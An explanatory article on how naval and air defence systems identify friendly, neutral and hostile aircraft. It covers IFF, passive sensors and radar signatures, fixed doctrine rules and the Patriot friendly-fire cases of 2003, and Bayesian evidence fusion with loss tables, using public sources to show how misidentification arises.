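Forces still sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former pilot said that a pilot on air defence first interrogates the other aircraft, then identifies it by sight if there is no friendly reply. The magazine could not confirm whether the F-15Es had their IFF on. In December, Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported that one US aircraft had shot down another, and that the Pentagon would now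 call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire. Neither case is yet evidence for or against IFF, because investigators had not given a cause in either report.

### Position reports and radio calls

*Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) lists IFF, ESM, tactical data links and ship broadcasts among the sources that naval systems use for identification.

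Units on Link 16 regularly broadcast their own position and identity in encrypted messages. If a radar track matches one of these reports, it is very probably that friendly unit. The report can still arrive late, contain a navigation error or be assigned to a neighbouring track. As with IFF, the absence of a report is only weak evidence that a track is not friendly, because many friendly aircraft have no Link 16 terminal and others may be out of radio contact.

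Most large merchant ships broadcast their name, identification number, position, course and speed on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which they carry mainly to avoid collisions. These messages help a warship's crew sort surface tracks, and the crew can check the reported position and speed against its own radar. But AIS has no encryption to prove who sent a message. The sending ship's crew enters some of the data by hand and can turn the equipment off, and many small boats do not carry it.

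A warship can also radio an unidentified aircraft and ask it to identify itself or change course. A change of course is more informative than a spoken answer because the ship can see it on radar. But military fighters mainly use UHF radio and airliners use VHF, so a call on one band will not reach an aircraft listening only to the other. Even a pilot who hears the call may not realise it is for them, particularly if the ship describes the aircraft by a position or speed that does not match the pilot's instruments.

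### Listening for radars

Electronic support measures (ESM), the passive receivers from the previous section, work without the target's cooperation. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (Taghavi, Song and colleagues, 2016) describes how to infer the platform from its radar pulses. The receiver measures the pulses' frequency, strength and length, and the interval between them. Software uses these measurements to infer the type of radar, and then which ships or aircraft carry it.

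The last step can be ambiguous because manufacturers sell the same radar to several countries and fit it to different aircraft. Iraq and France flew the same French-made aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War. Two air forces may fit different radars or radios to the same type of aircraft, which sometimes helps to tell them apart. ESM can also show when a radar changes from searching to tracking a single target. This can warn of an attack, although pilots also track ships in training or out of curiosity.

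Electronic support measures (ESM) can detect a target only when it transmits. An attacker can keep its radar off until late in its approach, so the absence of emissions is also weak evidence of a track's identity.

### Flight path and origin

Speed and height are available for almost every track, but they are more useful for ruling types out than for choosing between them. A track at twice the speed of sound cannot be an airliner in service today, but one at 450 knots and 30,000 feet could be an airliner or a fighter cruising to save fuel.

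Taghavi and colleagues use motion more systematically. Their software keeps a set of motion models for each class of target and runs a tracking filter for every class. When the next radar measurement arrives, the software raises the probability of the class whose models best predicted it. A hard turn would favour a fighter over an airliner, but straight and level flight would fit either. They demonstrated the method in a simulation with one ship, which doesn't show how accurate it would be at sea.

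A track's starting point can be stronger evidence. If a radar aircraft detects a fighter taking off from an enemy airfield, few people would dispute that the fighter is hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that this depends on tracking the fighter continuously, and the radar can lose it if it flies behind a mountain or close to a friendly aircraft. Civilian flights can also take off from airfields they share with military aircraft.

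An airliner's flight plan gives its route, its expected times and usually its transponder code. A track that matches all three is probably the airliner. A match on the route alone is weaker evidence, since a military aircraft can fly the same airway. Flights leave late or divert around storms, and a warship may not have the latest plan, so a mismatch is poor evidence of hostility.

Commanders sometimes use airspace to separate friends from enemies. They keep friendly aircraft out of a missile engagement zone, so missile crews can treat anything that enters as hostile. Friendly aircraft cross through set corridors, which commanders have to move frequently because an enemy can watch the traffic and learn where they are. The method requires no special equipment on the aircraft, but the pilot has to know the current corridor and navigate accurately, which may be impossible in a damaged aircraft.

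### What a radar echo reveals

Radar can also help classify an aircraft that neither replies nor transmits. When an object moves towards a radar at speed $v$, its echo returns at a slightly higher frequency. For a radar of wavelength $\lambda$, this Doppler shift is

$$f_D = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

At a radar wavelength of 3 centimetres, an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second shifts the echo's frequency by about 17 kilohertz. Parts that move relative to the airframe, such as blades, add further shifts around this one, called micro-Doppler.

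**Engine blades.** Jet intakes reflect radar waves strongly, and some of the waves bounce off the fan or compressor inside. A fan with 30 blades turning 100 times a second would add frequencies to the echo at 3,000-hertz intervals. The Office of Technology Assessment says this pattern should at least separate fighters, which have small, fast fans, from transports, which have large, slow ones. However, the pattern identifies the engine, and different aircraft can share one, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do. F-16 fighters also use either of two engine types.

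The radar needs a line of sight into the engine, which is usually best from roughly ahead. A ship has that view of an aircraft flying towards it, but a curved intake can hide the blades. A few milliseconds of observation may be enough if the pulses come quickly. A radar that waits for echoes from 150 kilometres away before sending its next pulse can send only 1,000 pulses a second, which is too few to measure a 3,000-hertz pattern unambiguously, so it has to switch to a faster pulse rate.

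**Rotors, propellers and wings.** *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (2023) explains that the micro-Doppler of a rotor depends on blade length, rotation rate, viewing angle and observation time. For a blade of length $L$ turning at $\omega$ radians per second, the largest shift relative to the body is approximately

$$f_{\max} = \frac{2L\omega}{\lambda}\cos\beta$$

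where $\beta$ is the angle between the line of sight and the plane of the rotor. A helicopter blade whose tip moves at 210 metres per second produces a shift of up to 14 kilohertz on a 3-centimetre radar that sees the rotor edge-on. From directly above or below, the shift is zero. A ship sees a distant helicopter almost edge-on, which is a favourable angle.

The short time a radar spends on each target is a bigger problem. If a four-bladed rotor turns five times a second, a blade passes the same point every 50 milliseconds. A search radar with a beam 1.5 degrees wide that rotates every four seconds illuminates each target for only about 17 milliseconds per rotation, so it may miss the strongest reflection and cannot time the interval between two. A radar that steers its beam electronically can keep it on a target for longer, but this leaves less time to search for others.

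Rotor signatures differ between helicopter types. *Characterization of Helicopter Rotor Blade Modulation in UHF and Microwave Bands* (2026) reports that three military helicopters produced distinct patterns, which repeated as each blade passed. The experiment measured the rotors' effect on radio signals and did not test identification by a ship's radar. The average spread in frequency was small, at most about 106 hertz, because the blades moved mostly sideways relative to the signal path.

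Small drones have fast rotors, so their micro-Doppler pattern repeats quickly, but *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) treats the blade echoes as much weaker than the body echo. *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis* (2025) adds that fine detail requires high resolution and a long observation. Flapping wings also produce micro-Doppler, which helps separate birds from drones. Wings flap much more slowly than rotors turn, so a radar may need to observe a bird for about a second to detect repeated wingbeats.

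An ordinary one-microsecond radar pulse cannot separate reflecting points less than about 150 metres apart in range, so an aircraft appears as one blob. A five-nanosecond pulse, or a longer one spread over an equivalent band of frequencies, can separate points 75 centimetres apart. The radar can then plot echo strength along the target's length, which is called a **range profile**.

A ship's range profile changes with the viewing angle. A 100-metre ship at 60 degrees to the line of sight covers about 50 metres of range, ignoring its width, much like a 50-metre ship seen end-on. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) cites earlier work in which a change of just one degree markedly altered the signal. If two reflecting points lie 20 metres apart across the line of sight, a one-degree turn changes the difference between their round-trip distances by about 70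 centimetres. That is seven wavelengths for a 10-centimetre radar, so the echoes can alternate between reinforcing and cancelling each other several times during the turn.

Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, measured how much software recognises ships better when it knows the angle from which the radar sees them. They trained it to recognise 93 individual ships from about 600,000 real range profiles. With a single profile, their best type of model was right 74% of the time without the angle and 79% with it. With a sequence of profiles, knowing the angle raised accuracy from about 80% to between 87% and 91%, depending on the model. In sequences, angles estimated from the ship's movement worked about as well as the reference angles.

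One short look can therefore give a useful profile, but several from different angles are better. Aircraft are probably harder to identify than these ships because they turn faster and, in a crosswind, their noses do not point along their tracks. The software also had only known ships to choose from. For aircraft, a navy would need a library covering each type from many angles and with different weapons attached, and it would probably have to get the data on a potential enemy's aircraft without that enemy's help.

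The strength of a radar echo depends on the target's size, shape, orientation and electrical properties. As the target turns, reflections from its different parts reinforce or cancel each other, so the echo strengthens and weakens. On a 10-centimetre radar, an airliner 35 metres across can go through a full cycle in less than a tenth of a degree of turn, while an object 2 metres across needs more than a degree. Rapid fluctuation is therefore a hint that the target is large, but the radar needs many closely spaced measurements to detect it, and one per antenna rotation is too few. A single strong echo is a poor guide to size because a small object can reflect strongly from some angles.

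All these methods classify the target, but other evidence must show who owns it. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, with the technology of the early 1990s, a few percent of the targets that noncooperative systems labelled hostile on test ranges were friendly. If nearly all the aircraft in the sky are friendly, such errors could destroy as many aircraft as the enemy does. The office suggested checking noncooperative results with IFF. If each method wrongly marks 10% of friends as hostile and the errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1%. Battle damage could make the errors correlated by breaking the transponder and changing the aircraft's signature at the same time.

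### Cameras

A camera can show a crew an airliner's windows or a fighter's missiles if the target is close enough. The sharpness of the image depends on the wavelength of the light and the width of the lens. At a range of 20 kilometres, an infrared camera working at 10 micrometres through a 10-centimetre lens cannot separate details less than about 2.4 metres apart. A fighter 13 metres across would span only about five such details. Visible light allows a much sharper image in theory, but haze, darkness and shimmering air limit what the camera can see. An aircraft at that range flying at 250 metres per second could reach the ship in only 80 seconds.

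A commander can send a fighter to look at an unknown aircraft from nearby, but this takes time and puts the pilot at risk, and the pilot may still misidentify the aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes a trade journal as saying that the Soviet Su-27 resembled the US F-14 from directly ahead or behind, and that from some angles it resembled the front of the F-16.

### Inferring hostility

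Hostile aircraft send no equivalent of the encrypted reply that identifies a friend. Equipment that only the enemy uses, or a take-off from an enemy base, can show whose side an aircraft is on. Crews judge whether it is about to attack mostly by its behaviour, such as flying directly at the ship, descending, not answering radio calls or pointing a tracking radar at the ship. Each of these has innocent explanations, and a single explanation can account for several of them. An airliner descending towards an airport beyond the ship, with its crew on another radio frequency, would show the first three.

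Crews also tend to assume that if one aircraft in a formation is hostile, the others are too. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that this "guilt by association" is usually right, but it would misidentify a friendly fighter chasing an enemy as hostile. In training exercises, gunners who had just come under attack were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, although the attack was not evidence about that aircraft.

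Interference and deception can weaken any of the sources in the table, but each one also fails in ordinary conditions.

| Source | Question it helps answer | Normal failure |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | Is this a friend? | A friend is silent because of a fault, a wrong key or a switched-off transponder |
| Civil IFF modes | Which flight is this, and how high is it? | The code is wrong, or a military aircraft is using the same mode |
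| Link 16 position report | Is a friendly unit at this position? | The report is missing, late or attached to the wrong track |
| AIS | Which ship is this? | The equipment is off, absent or sending wrong data |
| Radio challenge | Will it identify itself or turn away? | The pilot does not hear the call or does not recognise who it is for |
| ESM | What radar is it using? | The target is not transmitting, or several countries use the same radar |
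| Speed and height | Which types could fly like this? | A fighter flies like an airliner |
| Point of origin | Where did it take off? | The track breaks, or civil and military aircraft share the airfield |
| Corridor or flight plan | Is it where an expected flight should be? | The flight is late or off course, or the ship has an old plan |
| Engine or rotor modulation | What engine or rotor does it have? | The angle is poor, the look is too short, or other types share the engine |
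| Range profile | How long is it, and how are its reflecting parts arranged? | The angle is uncertain, or different targets look alike |
| Echo fluctuation | Roughly how large is it? | The radar takes too few measurements |
| Camera | What does it look like? | Distance, haze or darkness hides the details, or the types look alike |
| Behaviour | Is it acting like an attacker? | A harmless aircraft has another reason for the same behaviour |

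## How do fixed rules label a track?

A doctrine statement is the simplest way to label a track from sensor readings such as its speed, height, course and IFF reply. It is an if-then rule that the crew sets in advance. When a track meets all the rule's conditions, the combat system labels the track or acts on it.

According to Bath, doctrine in today's combat systems contains the crew's expectations about who the likely enemy is, what weapons it has and how it will probably attack. Given those expectations, the identification rules specify what further sensor evidence the system needs before it assigns an identity.

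Aegis crews use identification statements to label tracks, typically those of airliners, which fly at predictable heights and speeds. IFF statements set the ranges and bearings in which the system automatically queries aircraft. Drop-track statements remove probable clutter from the displays. Weapons statements either prepare an engagement so that an operator only has to press the fire button, or carry it out automatically. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the US Navy's specification for combat system manuals, describes people entering doctrine by hand to select and adjust the system's automated reactions.

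### Five rules and three tracks

The rules below, including their numbers, are invented. The ship using them is escorting an aircraft carrier. Its combat system labels a track "unknown" if the track meets none of the rules.

| Rule | Conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted reply | Gives a valid encrypted IFF reply | Friend |
| Low and fast | Below 1,000 feet, faster than 450 knots, will pass within 2 nautical miles of the ship, no encrypted reply | Hostile; alert the crew |
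| Airway | Inside a civil airway, 25,000 to 41,000 feet, 350 to 520 knots, sending the IFF code in a flight plan | Neutral |
| Return corridor | Inside the corridor for aircraft returning to the carrier, below 10,000 feet, slower than 450 knots | Assumed friend |
| Closing | Faster than 400 knots, will pass within 5 nautical miles of the ship, no encrypted reply | Suspect |

Three tracks then appear:

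| Track | Height | Speed | Will pass the ship at | IFF reply | Rules met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in its airway | 35,000 ft | 460 knots | 15 nautical miles | Code in its flight plan | Airway |
| Fighter in the return corridor, transponder broken | 8,000 ft | 420 knots | 3 nautical miles | None | Return corridor; closing |
| Low, fast object | 100 ft | 550 knots | 0 nautical miles | None | Low and fast; closing |

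The airliner meets only the airway rule, so the system labels it neutral. The low object meets two rules, one for hostile and one for suspect. Both labels mark it as dangerous, and a designer can give the more specific rule priority. But the system infers "hostile" from behaviour, so it would give the same label to a friendly jet flying low with a failed transponder.

The fighter is harder to label because it matches two rules that contradict each other. If the system applies the first matching rule in the table, the fighter is an assumed friend, but it would be a suspect if the two rules were swapped. If the system always picks the more threatening label, the fighter is a suspect, and under weapons free the crew may shoot it down. If the system picks the friendlier label, an enemy aircraft that strays into the corridor at the right height and speed also becomes an assumed friend. The system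 could instead leave the track unknown and alert an operator, which is probably the best choice if there is time. Whoever sets the order of the rules, perhaps weeks before the flight, therefore decides whether the pilot or the ship bears the risk.

Suppose the airliner leaves its airway to avoid a storm. It no longer meets the airway rule, so it becomes unknown unless it meets another rule. If the detour would take it within 5 nautical miles of the ship, it meets the closing rule and becomes a suspect, even though it is only avoiding the storm. The designer could let a track keep its old label when it stops meeting a rule. This would protect the airliner, but also an attacker that had once met the conditions for "neutral".

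### Rules on real ships

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives a sample doctrine statement for the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which protects US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. It sets separate conditions for a short-range missile, a close-in gun and decoys. For the missile, the target must be an air track from radar, with its identity threshold set at "unknown", flying at 500 knots or more. The target must also have failed once to give a valid encrypted IFF reply. The system may then fire automatically, with two missiles authorised. The conditions for the gun include the same minimum target speed but no failed IFF query. The decoys are semi-automatic.

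Operators can also set limits on the target's height and on how close it will pass to the ship. The sample, which illustrates the format and is not any ship's actual setting, leaves these blank. Without them, the conditions for a missile could also fit an unidentified airliner with a strong tailwind, because airliners sometimes exceed 500 knots over the ground.

Operators assign each statement to a geographic sector around the ship, so they can use stricter conditions towards a busy airway than towards open sea. They also choose how readily the system responds, with settings such as "normal" and "sensitive". The software translates each setting into a minimum track quality, measured as the logarithm of the expected number of hours between false tracks. The "sensitive" setting has a lower minimum so that the system can respond sooner. If a sensor produces one false track a day, its new tracks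 have a quality of $\log_{10} 24 = 1.38$. The engineers allow an automatic missile launch to be false only a hundredth as often as a recommendation to an operator, so a launch needs a track quality 2 points higher.

This score measures whether a track is real, so even a friendly helicopter can have an excellent score. Prengaman and colleagues treat attacking friendly forces as a separate, very serious danger, which the system can prevent only with good automatic identification.

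CEC, the network on which ships share radar measurements, can apply one set of identification rules to a whole group. An operator enters these rules, called the composite identification doctrine, at a single ship, the net control unit, and every other unit applies them. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, the rules use a track's velocity, its position relative to borders and airways, and its IFF replies. Before CEC existed, Phillips and Prettyman's *Battle Group Antiair Warfare Coordination* described a 1981 plan for an Aegis cruiser to send doctrine to the rest of its group. Thomas and colleagues describe SSDS and CEC exchanging identification doctrine on carriers.

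Two ships can give one aircraft different labels if their crews chose different conditions. Shared rules prevent this, but they also spread mistakes. If the net control unit enters an airway 20 miles from its true position, every ship will fail to recognise the same airliners. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly warns that many copies of an autonomous weapon can fail in the same way at once, whereas different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions. CEC lets operators on other ships view the doctrine in force, so one of them could notice the misplaced airway, but only by checking the rules.

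### Urgent and hostile are different things

Besides identifying a track, the crew or the system ranks its threat by how soon the ship must deal with it. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* lists "tracking and identification" separately from "threat evaluation and threat-to-weapon pairing". For the carrier system, Thomas and colleagues divide identification between CEC and SSDS but assign threat evaluation to SSDS alone.

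Suppose the low object in the example is 12 nautical miles from the ship and the returning fighter is 30. The object could reach the ship in about 80 seconds and the fighter in a little over four minutes. An enemy patrol aircraft 150 miles away is flying away from the ship. Ranking the tracks only by how soon they could arrive puts the friendly fighter second and the enemy aircraft last. That is a sensible order for examining the tracks, but a poor guide to which side each one belongs to.

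People confuse a track's identity with its threat rank partly because both depend on the same readings. A fast track heading for the ship is urgent whoever owns it, but the closing rule also uses its speed and course to label it "suspect". If the software then ranks suspects above unknowns, it counts the same speed and course twice. An operator who sees a suspect at the top of the threat list may take the label and the rank as two independent warnings.

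In Bath's account, the system decides whether to engage a track by comparing its identity, characteristics and motion with doctrine. In the SSDS sample, an unknown track can be urgent enough to trigger an automatic missile launch even if no one has shown that it is hostile. This is reasonable if the track is an anti-ship missile, but much harder to justify if it could be an aircraft.

### What rules do well

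The main advantage of rules is speed. In an example from Prengaman and colleagues, a supersonic missile reaches the ship 20 seconds after it appears over the horizon, and a typical manual decision would take 15 of those seconds.

Rules also always give the same readings the same label, so a crew can test its doctrine on recorded or simulated traffic before relying on it. A commander can read a doctrine statement and change a number they disagree with. After an accident, investigators can establish exactly which conditions a track met.

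A long list of rules is harder to check than a single rule because rules can combine in unexpected ways. A track can in principle meet or fail five rules in 32 combinations, and twenty rules in about a million. Many combinations are impossible. For example, no track is both below 1,000 feet and above 25,000 feet. But a crew that has approved each rule separately may still be surprised by the label that several rules produce together.

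### When the conditions fit the wrong aircraft

A system can follow its rules correctly and still attack a friendly aircraft. A US Army Patriot battery did this in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is land-based, but it labels tracks in much the same way as naval systems. On the night of 22 March, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, heading straight for the battery's crew. The crew queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

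The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it began its descent. Another criterion was the lack of an IFF reply. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. A senior RAF source told the aviation outlet FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met Patriot's criteria.

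The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. This is the clearest evidence here that rules depend on what the people writing them expect to happen. The criteria were written for missiles from anywhere in the world, but the crew was working under the route that its own side's aircraft used to return. Patriot's automatic mode may have had a similar problem. CNAS (2017) recounts a contractor's engineer saying that the mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping ballistic missiles. A defence against incoming warheads has much less need to allow for friendly aircraft.

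A rule also does not account for how reliable a reading is unless someone adds that as a condition. Patriot could not distinguish a transponder that had no power from a missile that had no transponder. On 2 April another battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference, according to CNAS. The battery fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, for reasons investigators could not fully explain. A fixed condition is either met or not, whereas software that weighs evidence by probability can give a doubtful reading less influence.

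A rule that is almost always right can still cause deaths if a system applies it often enough. The coalition had 60 Patriot batteries in the war, and its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A US government panel quoted by CNAS put the number of possible encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft in the millions. If one encounter in a million led to a wrong match, three million encounters would produce three wrong matches.

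### How designers respond

The tighter conditions proposed by the RAF board would have made a descending Tornado less likely to match the rule for a missile, but a missile outside the known list might not match either. Narrow rules are safer for friendly aircraft when the intelligence on enemy missiles is good, but poor intelligence makes them more dangerous for the defenders.

The system can require a track to meet the conditions for several seconds before labelling it. The Ministry of Defence says that if the Patriot crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had about a minute, so they could have waited ten seconds. The same wait would use up half the time available against a supersonic missile that arrives in 20 seconds.

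A hard threshold can make a label flicker. Suppose an aircraft flies at 405 knots and the system's speed estimates have a standard deviation of 10 knots. About 31% of the estimates will fall below the closing rule's 400-knot limit, so the label will keep switching between suspect and unknown. With hysteresis, the system applies the suspect label above 400 knots but removes it only below 370, and only about 0.02% of the estimates would fall that low. This steadies the display, but the 400-knot limit is still arbitrary, and an attacker approaching at 350 knots will almost never meet the closing rule. Predictable rules are easier for a crew to test, but CNAS warns that adversaries can exploit an automated system whose behaviour they can predict.

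A rule can tentatively label a track "suspect" or "assumed friend". Under weapons tight, wrongly labeling an aircraft "suspect" mostly diverts operators' attention, but under weapons free the label does not protect the aircraft from being fired on.

**Operator confirmation.** The system can recommend a label or an engagement and leave the decision to a person, who may know, for example, that a fighter with a broken radio is due back. This helps only if the person has time and information that the rule did not use. The Patriot crew had to approve the shot at the Tornado, but their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft returning home.

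## How does software weigh evidence that conflicts?

Software that works with probabilities compares how often a friend, a neutral and an enemy would each fail to reply to an IFF query, whereas a fixed rule only checks whether the track replied. The software makes the same comparison for the track's course and any other evidence, then combines the results, so evidence for one label can partly offset evidence for another.

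NATO's standard for weighing conflicting identification evidence is STANAG 4162, the Identification Data Combining Process. It applies Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives. A new edition replaced the 2009 one in May 2023, according to the Standards.ie catalogue entry *STANAG 4162* (2009). Engineers who worked with earlier editions have explained the method publicly. Bodenmüller describes how Airbus built it into naval and ground command systems. Stroscher and Schneider, who worked for the German company IABG and had helped to develop the standard, describe a prototype for a German air defence control centre in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*.

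### From sensor report to probability

Suppose an aircraft is closing on a ship and has not answered the ship's encrypted IFF query. The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at the evidence on this track, the crew expects 60% of aircraft to be friendly, 38% neutral and 2% hostile, as in the earlier IFF example. These starting probabilities are the priors, which Bodenmüller calls the force mix ratio.

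The software first assigns the IFF result to a track and reduces it to a declaration, in this case "no valid reply". It then looks up the declaration in a **source probability matrix**, a table of how the sensor performs against each kind of object it can distinguish. Encrypted IFF can only separate aircraft with a working transponder and the right key from all other aircraft.

| Declaration | Working transponder, right key | No working transponder, or wrong key |
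|---|---|---|
| Valid reply | 0.98 | 0 |
| No valid reply | 0.02 | 1 |

The software takes the row for "no valid reply", which gives the **likelihood vector** (0.02, 1). These values are the probabilities of getting no valid reply from each kind of object. They are easy to confuse with the probabilities that the object is of each kind, which the software cannot calculate without the priors.

A **mapping matrix** then connects transponders to sides. If 97% of friendly aircraft have a working transponder and the right key, the chance that a friend gives no valid reply is

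$$0.97 \times 0.02 + 0.03 \times 1 \approx 0.05$$

Neutral and hostile aircraft do not have the key, so for them the chance is 1. The likelihood vector for friend, neutral and hostile is therefore (0.05, 1, 1). Bodenmüller's systems commonly use six output classes, which separate civil from military craft for own forces, enemy forces and non-aligned countries. Any set of classes must cover every possibility without overlap.

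Because the two matrices are separate, engineers can measure a sensor's performance once, while operators adjust the mapping to local conditions. For example, Bodenmüller suggests using a different mapping matrix when a radar is being jammed. The mapping can also be unreliable. For merchant ships, Bodenmüller's software can read the country of registration from the identification number in an AIS broadcast and look up whether that country is friendly. But many merchant ships have owners and crews from other countries, so the country of registration may not show whether a ship is friendly.

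The aircraft's course goes through the same steps. Suppose that 20% of friends, 10% of neutrals and 80% of enemies in the area would be on a closing course. The software multiplies the prior for each class by the likelihoods, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(B_j \mid D_1, D_2) = \frac{P(B_j)\,P(D_1 \mid B_j)\,P(D_2 \mid B_j)}{\sum_k P(B_k)\,P(D_1 \mid B_k)\,P(D_2 \mid B_k)}$$

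Here $B_j$ is a class and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two declarations.

| | Friend | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Chance of no IFF reply | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a closing course | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Probability after the evidence | 10% | 63% | 27% |

As before, the missing reply on its own would raise the probability of an enemy only to about 5%. An enemy is eight times as likely as a neutral aircraft to fly a closing course, and this evidence accounts for most of the rise to 27%. The aircraft is still most likely neutral.

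### When the software should raise an alarm

A final percentage can hide conflicting evidence. A 27% chance that a track is an enemy could come from two weak pieces of evidence or from two strong ones that contradict each other. A crew would want to know which, so the process includes separate checks for conflict.

Before combining two likelihood vectors, the software tests whether one makes a class very likely while the other makes it very unlikely, and whether they strongly favour different classes. These tests would detect a conflict if an aircraft gave a valid encrypted reply while another source reported it attacking friendly forces. For long vectors, the software can also calculate a statistical distance between them and compare it with a threshold. After combining all the evidence, it compares the result with the priors in a similar way.

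In the worked example, the missing reply and the closing course are consistent with each other, since an enemy would produce both, but they conflict with the priors. Together they favour an enemy over a neutral by 8 to 1 and over a friend by 80 to 1, while the priors make an enemy very unlikely. With suitable thresholds, the software would alert the operator to this conflict. Either the aircraft is one of the rare enemies, or it is a harmless aircraft behaving unusually, or the priors are out of date. The software cannot determine which, but an operator may be able to find out.

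### From probability to label

The most probable label is not always the best one to act on, because some mistakes cost more than others. Let $p$ be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, $L_{hit}$ the loss from firing on an aircraft that is not hostile, and $L_{miss}$ the loss from sparing an attacker. Treating the track as hostile has an expected loss of $(1-p)L_{hit}$, and sparing it has an expected loss of $pL_{miss}$. Treating it as hostile is therefore the better choice only if

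$$\frac{L_{miss}}{L_{hit}} > \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{0.733}{0.267} = 2.75$$

Firing would be justified only if failing to engage an attacker were at least 2.75 times as bad as hitting a friend or neutral. A commander who thought the two errors equally bad should hold fire.

The NATO process extends this to more labels with a **loss table**, which gives a loss for every combination of label and true class. The software multiplies each loss by the probability of that class, adds the results for each label, and recommends the label with the lowest total. If the totals are too close, Bodenmüller advises falling back on rules. The losses below are invented.

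| Label | Loss if friend or neutral (73%) | Loss if hostile (27%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Suspect | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Neutral | 0 | 20 | 5.3 |

"Suspect" has the lowest expected loss because the label does fairly little harm if it is wrong, whether or not the track is hostile. That assumption makes sense under weapons tight. Under weapons free, wrongly applying "suspect" could do nearly as much harm as wrongly applying "hostile". If the loss for labeling a friend or neutral "suspect" rises from 2 to 10, the label's expected loss becomes 8.4, and "neutral" has the lowest total. A loss table written for one weapons status can therefore lead to a dangerous choice of label under another.

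Stroscher and Schneider prepare a separate loss table for each combination of circumstances, including the alert state. Bodenmüller also switches tables when a target enters a ship's self-defence zone. Switching tables does not change the probabilities, so a track can go from neutral to suspect because tension has risen, without any new information about the track itself. An operator who sees the label change could easily assume that a sensor had found something.

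The harm from missing an attacker is harder to estimate than the table suggests, because a ship that holds fire may get another chance. With the three layers of defence from the earlier raid example, giving up the first layer to gather more evidence raises a single attacker's chance of getting through from 0.8% to 4%. If waiting settles the aircraft's identity, firing at once is better only if losing the ship is more than about 86 times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft (2.75 divided by the 0.032 increase in risk). When only one layer remains, the ratio returns to about 2.75, or slightly more if the last shot might fail.

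### How much depends on the prior

In the table below, the prior probability of an enemy changes, while the evidence and the ratio of friends to neutrals stay the same.

| Prior probability of hostile | Probability after the evidence | Break-even ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.4% | 28 |
| 2% | 27% | 2.75 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 82% | 0.2 |

If one aircraft in ten is hostile, the crew should treat this track as hostile even if missing an attacker is no worse than hitting a friendly aircraft. If one in 500 is hostile, they should do so only if missing an attacker is at least 28 times as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft.

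If the authorities close the airspace to civilian flights, leaving 98% friends and 2% enemies, the probability that the silent, approaching aircraft is hostile rises from 27% to 62%, because there are no longer any neutrals to explain the silence. But if an airliner enters anyway, the software cannot classify it as neutral, because it has given neutrals a prior of zero and no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. It is much safer to give a small prior to every class that could turn up.

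Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, examined a larger case for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. The case used four imperfect sources: IFF, visual observation, a noncooperative sensor and reports from a data network. Together they could produce 54 combinations of readings. If a rule declares each combination either hostile or friendly, there are $2^{54}$ possible rules, or about 18 quadrillion.

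Ralston reduced the number of rules worth considering to 55 by ranking the combinations of readings by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting those readings from an enemy divided by the probability of getting them from a friend. Each rule declares combinations hostile in order, starting with the highest ratio, and stops at a different point in the ranking. For any given share of friends wrongly declared hostile, no other rule correctly identifies more enemies.

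The order of the ranking depends only on the sensors, and the stopping point depends only on the priors and the losses. If a commander becomes more worried about friendly fire, the software can move the stopping point without changing anything else. Written rules combine sensor evidence, priors and losses. Ralston gives the example of a rule to engage only if visual identification or a noncooperative sensor indicates an enemy and neither IFF nor the network indicates a friend, but readers can't tell from its wording how many friends its author was willing to risk.

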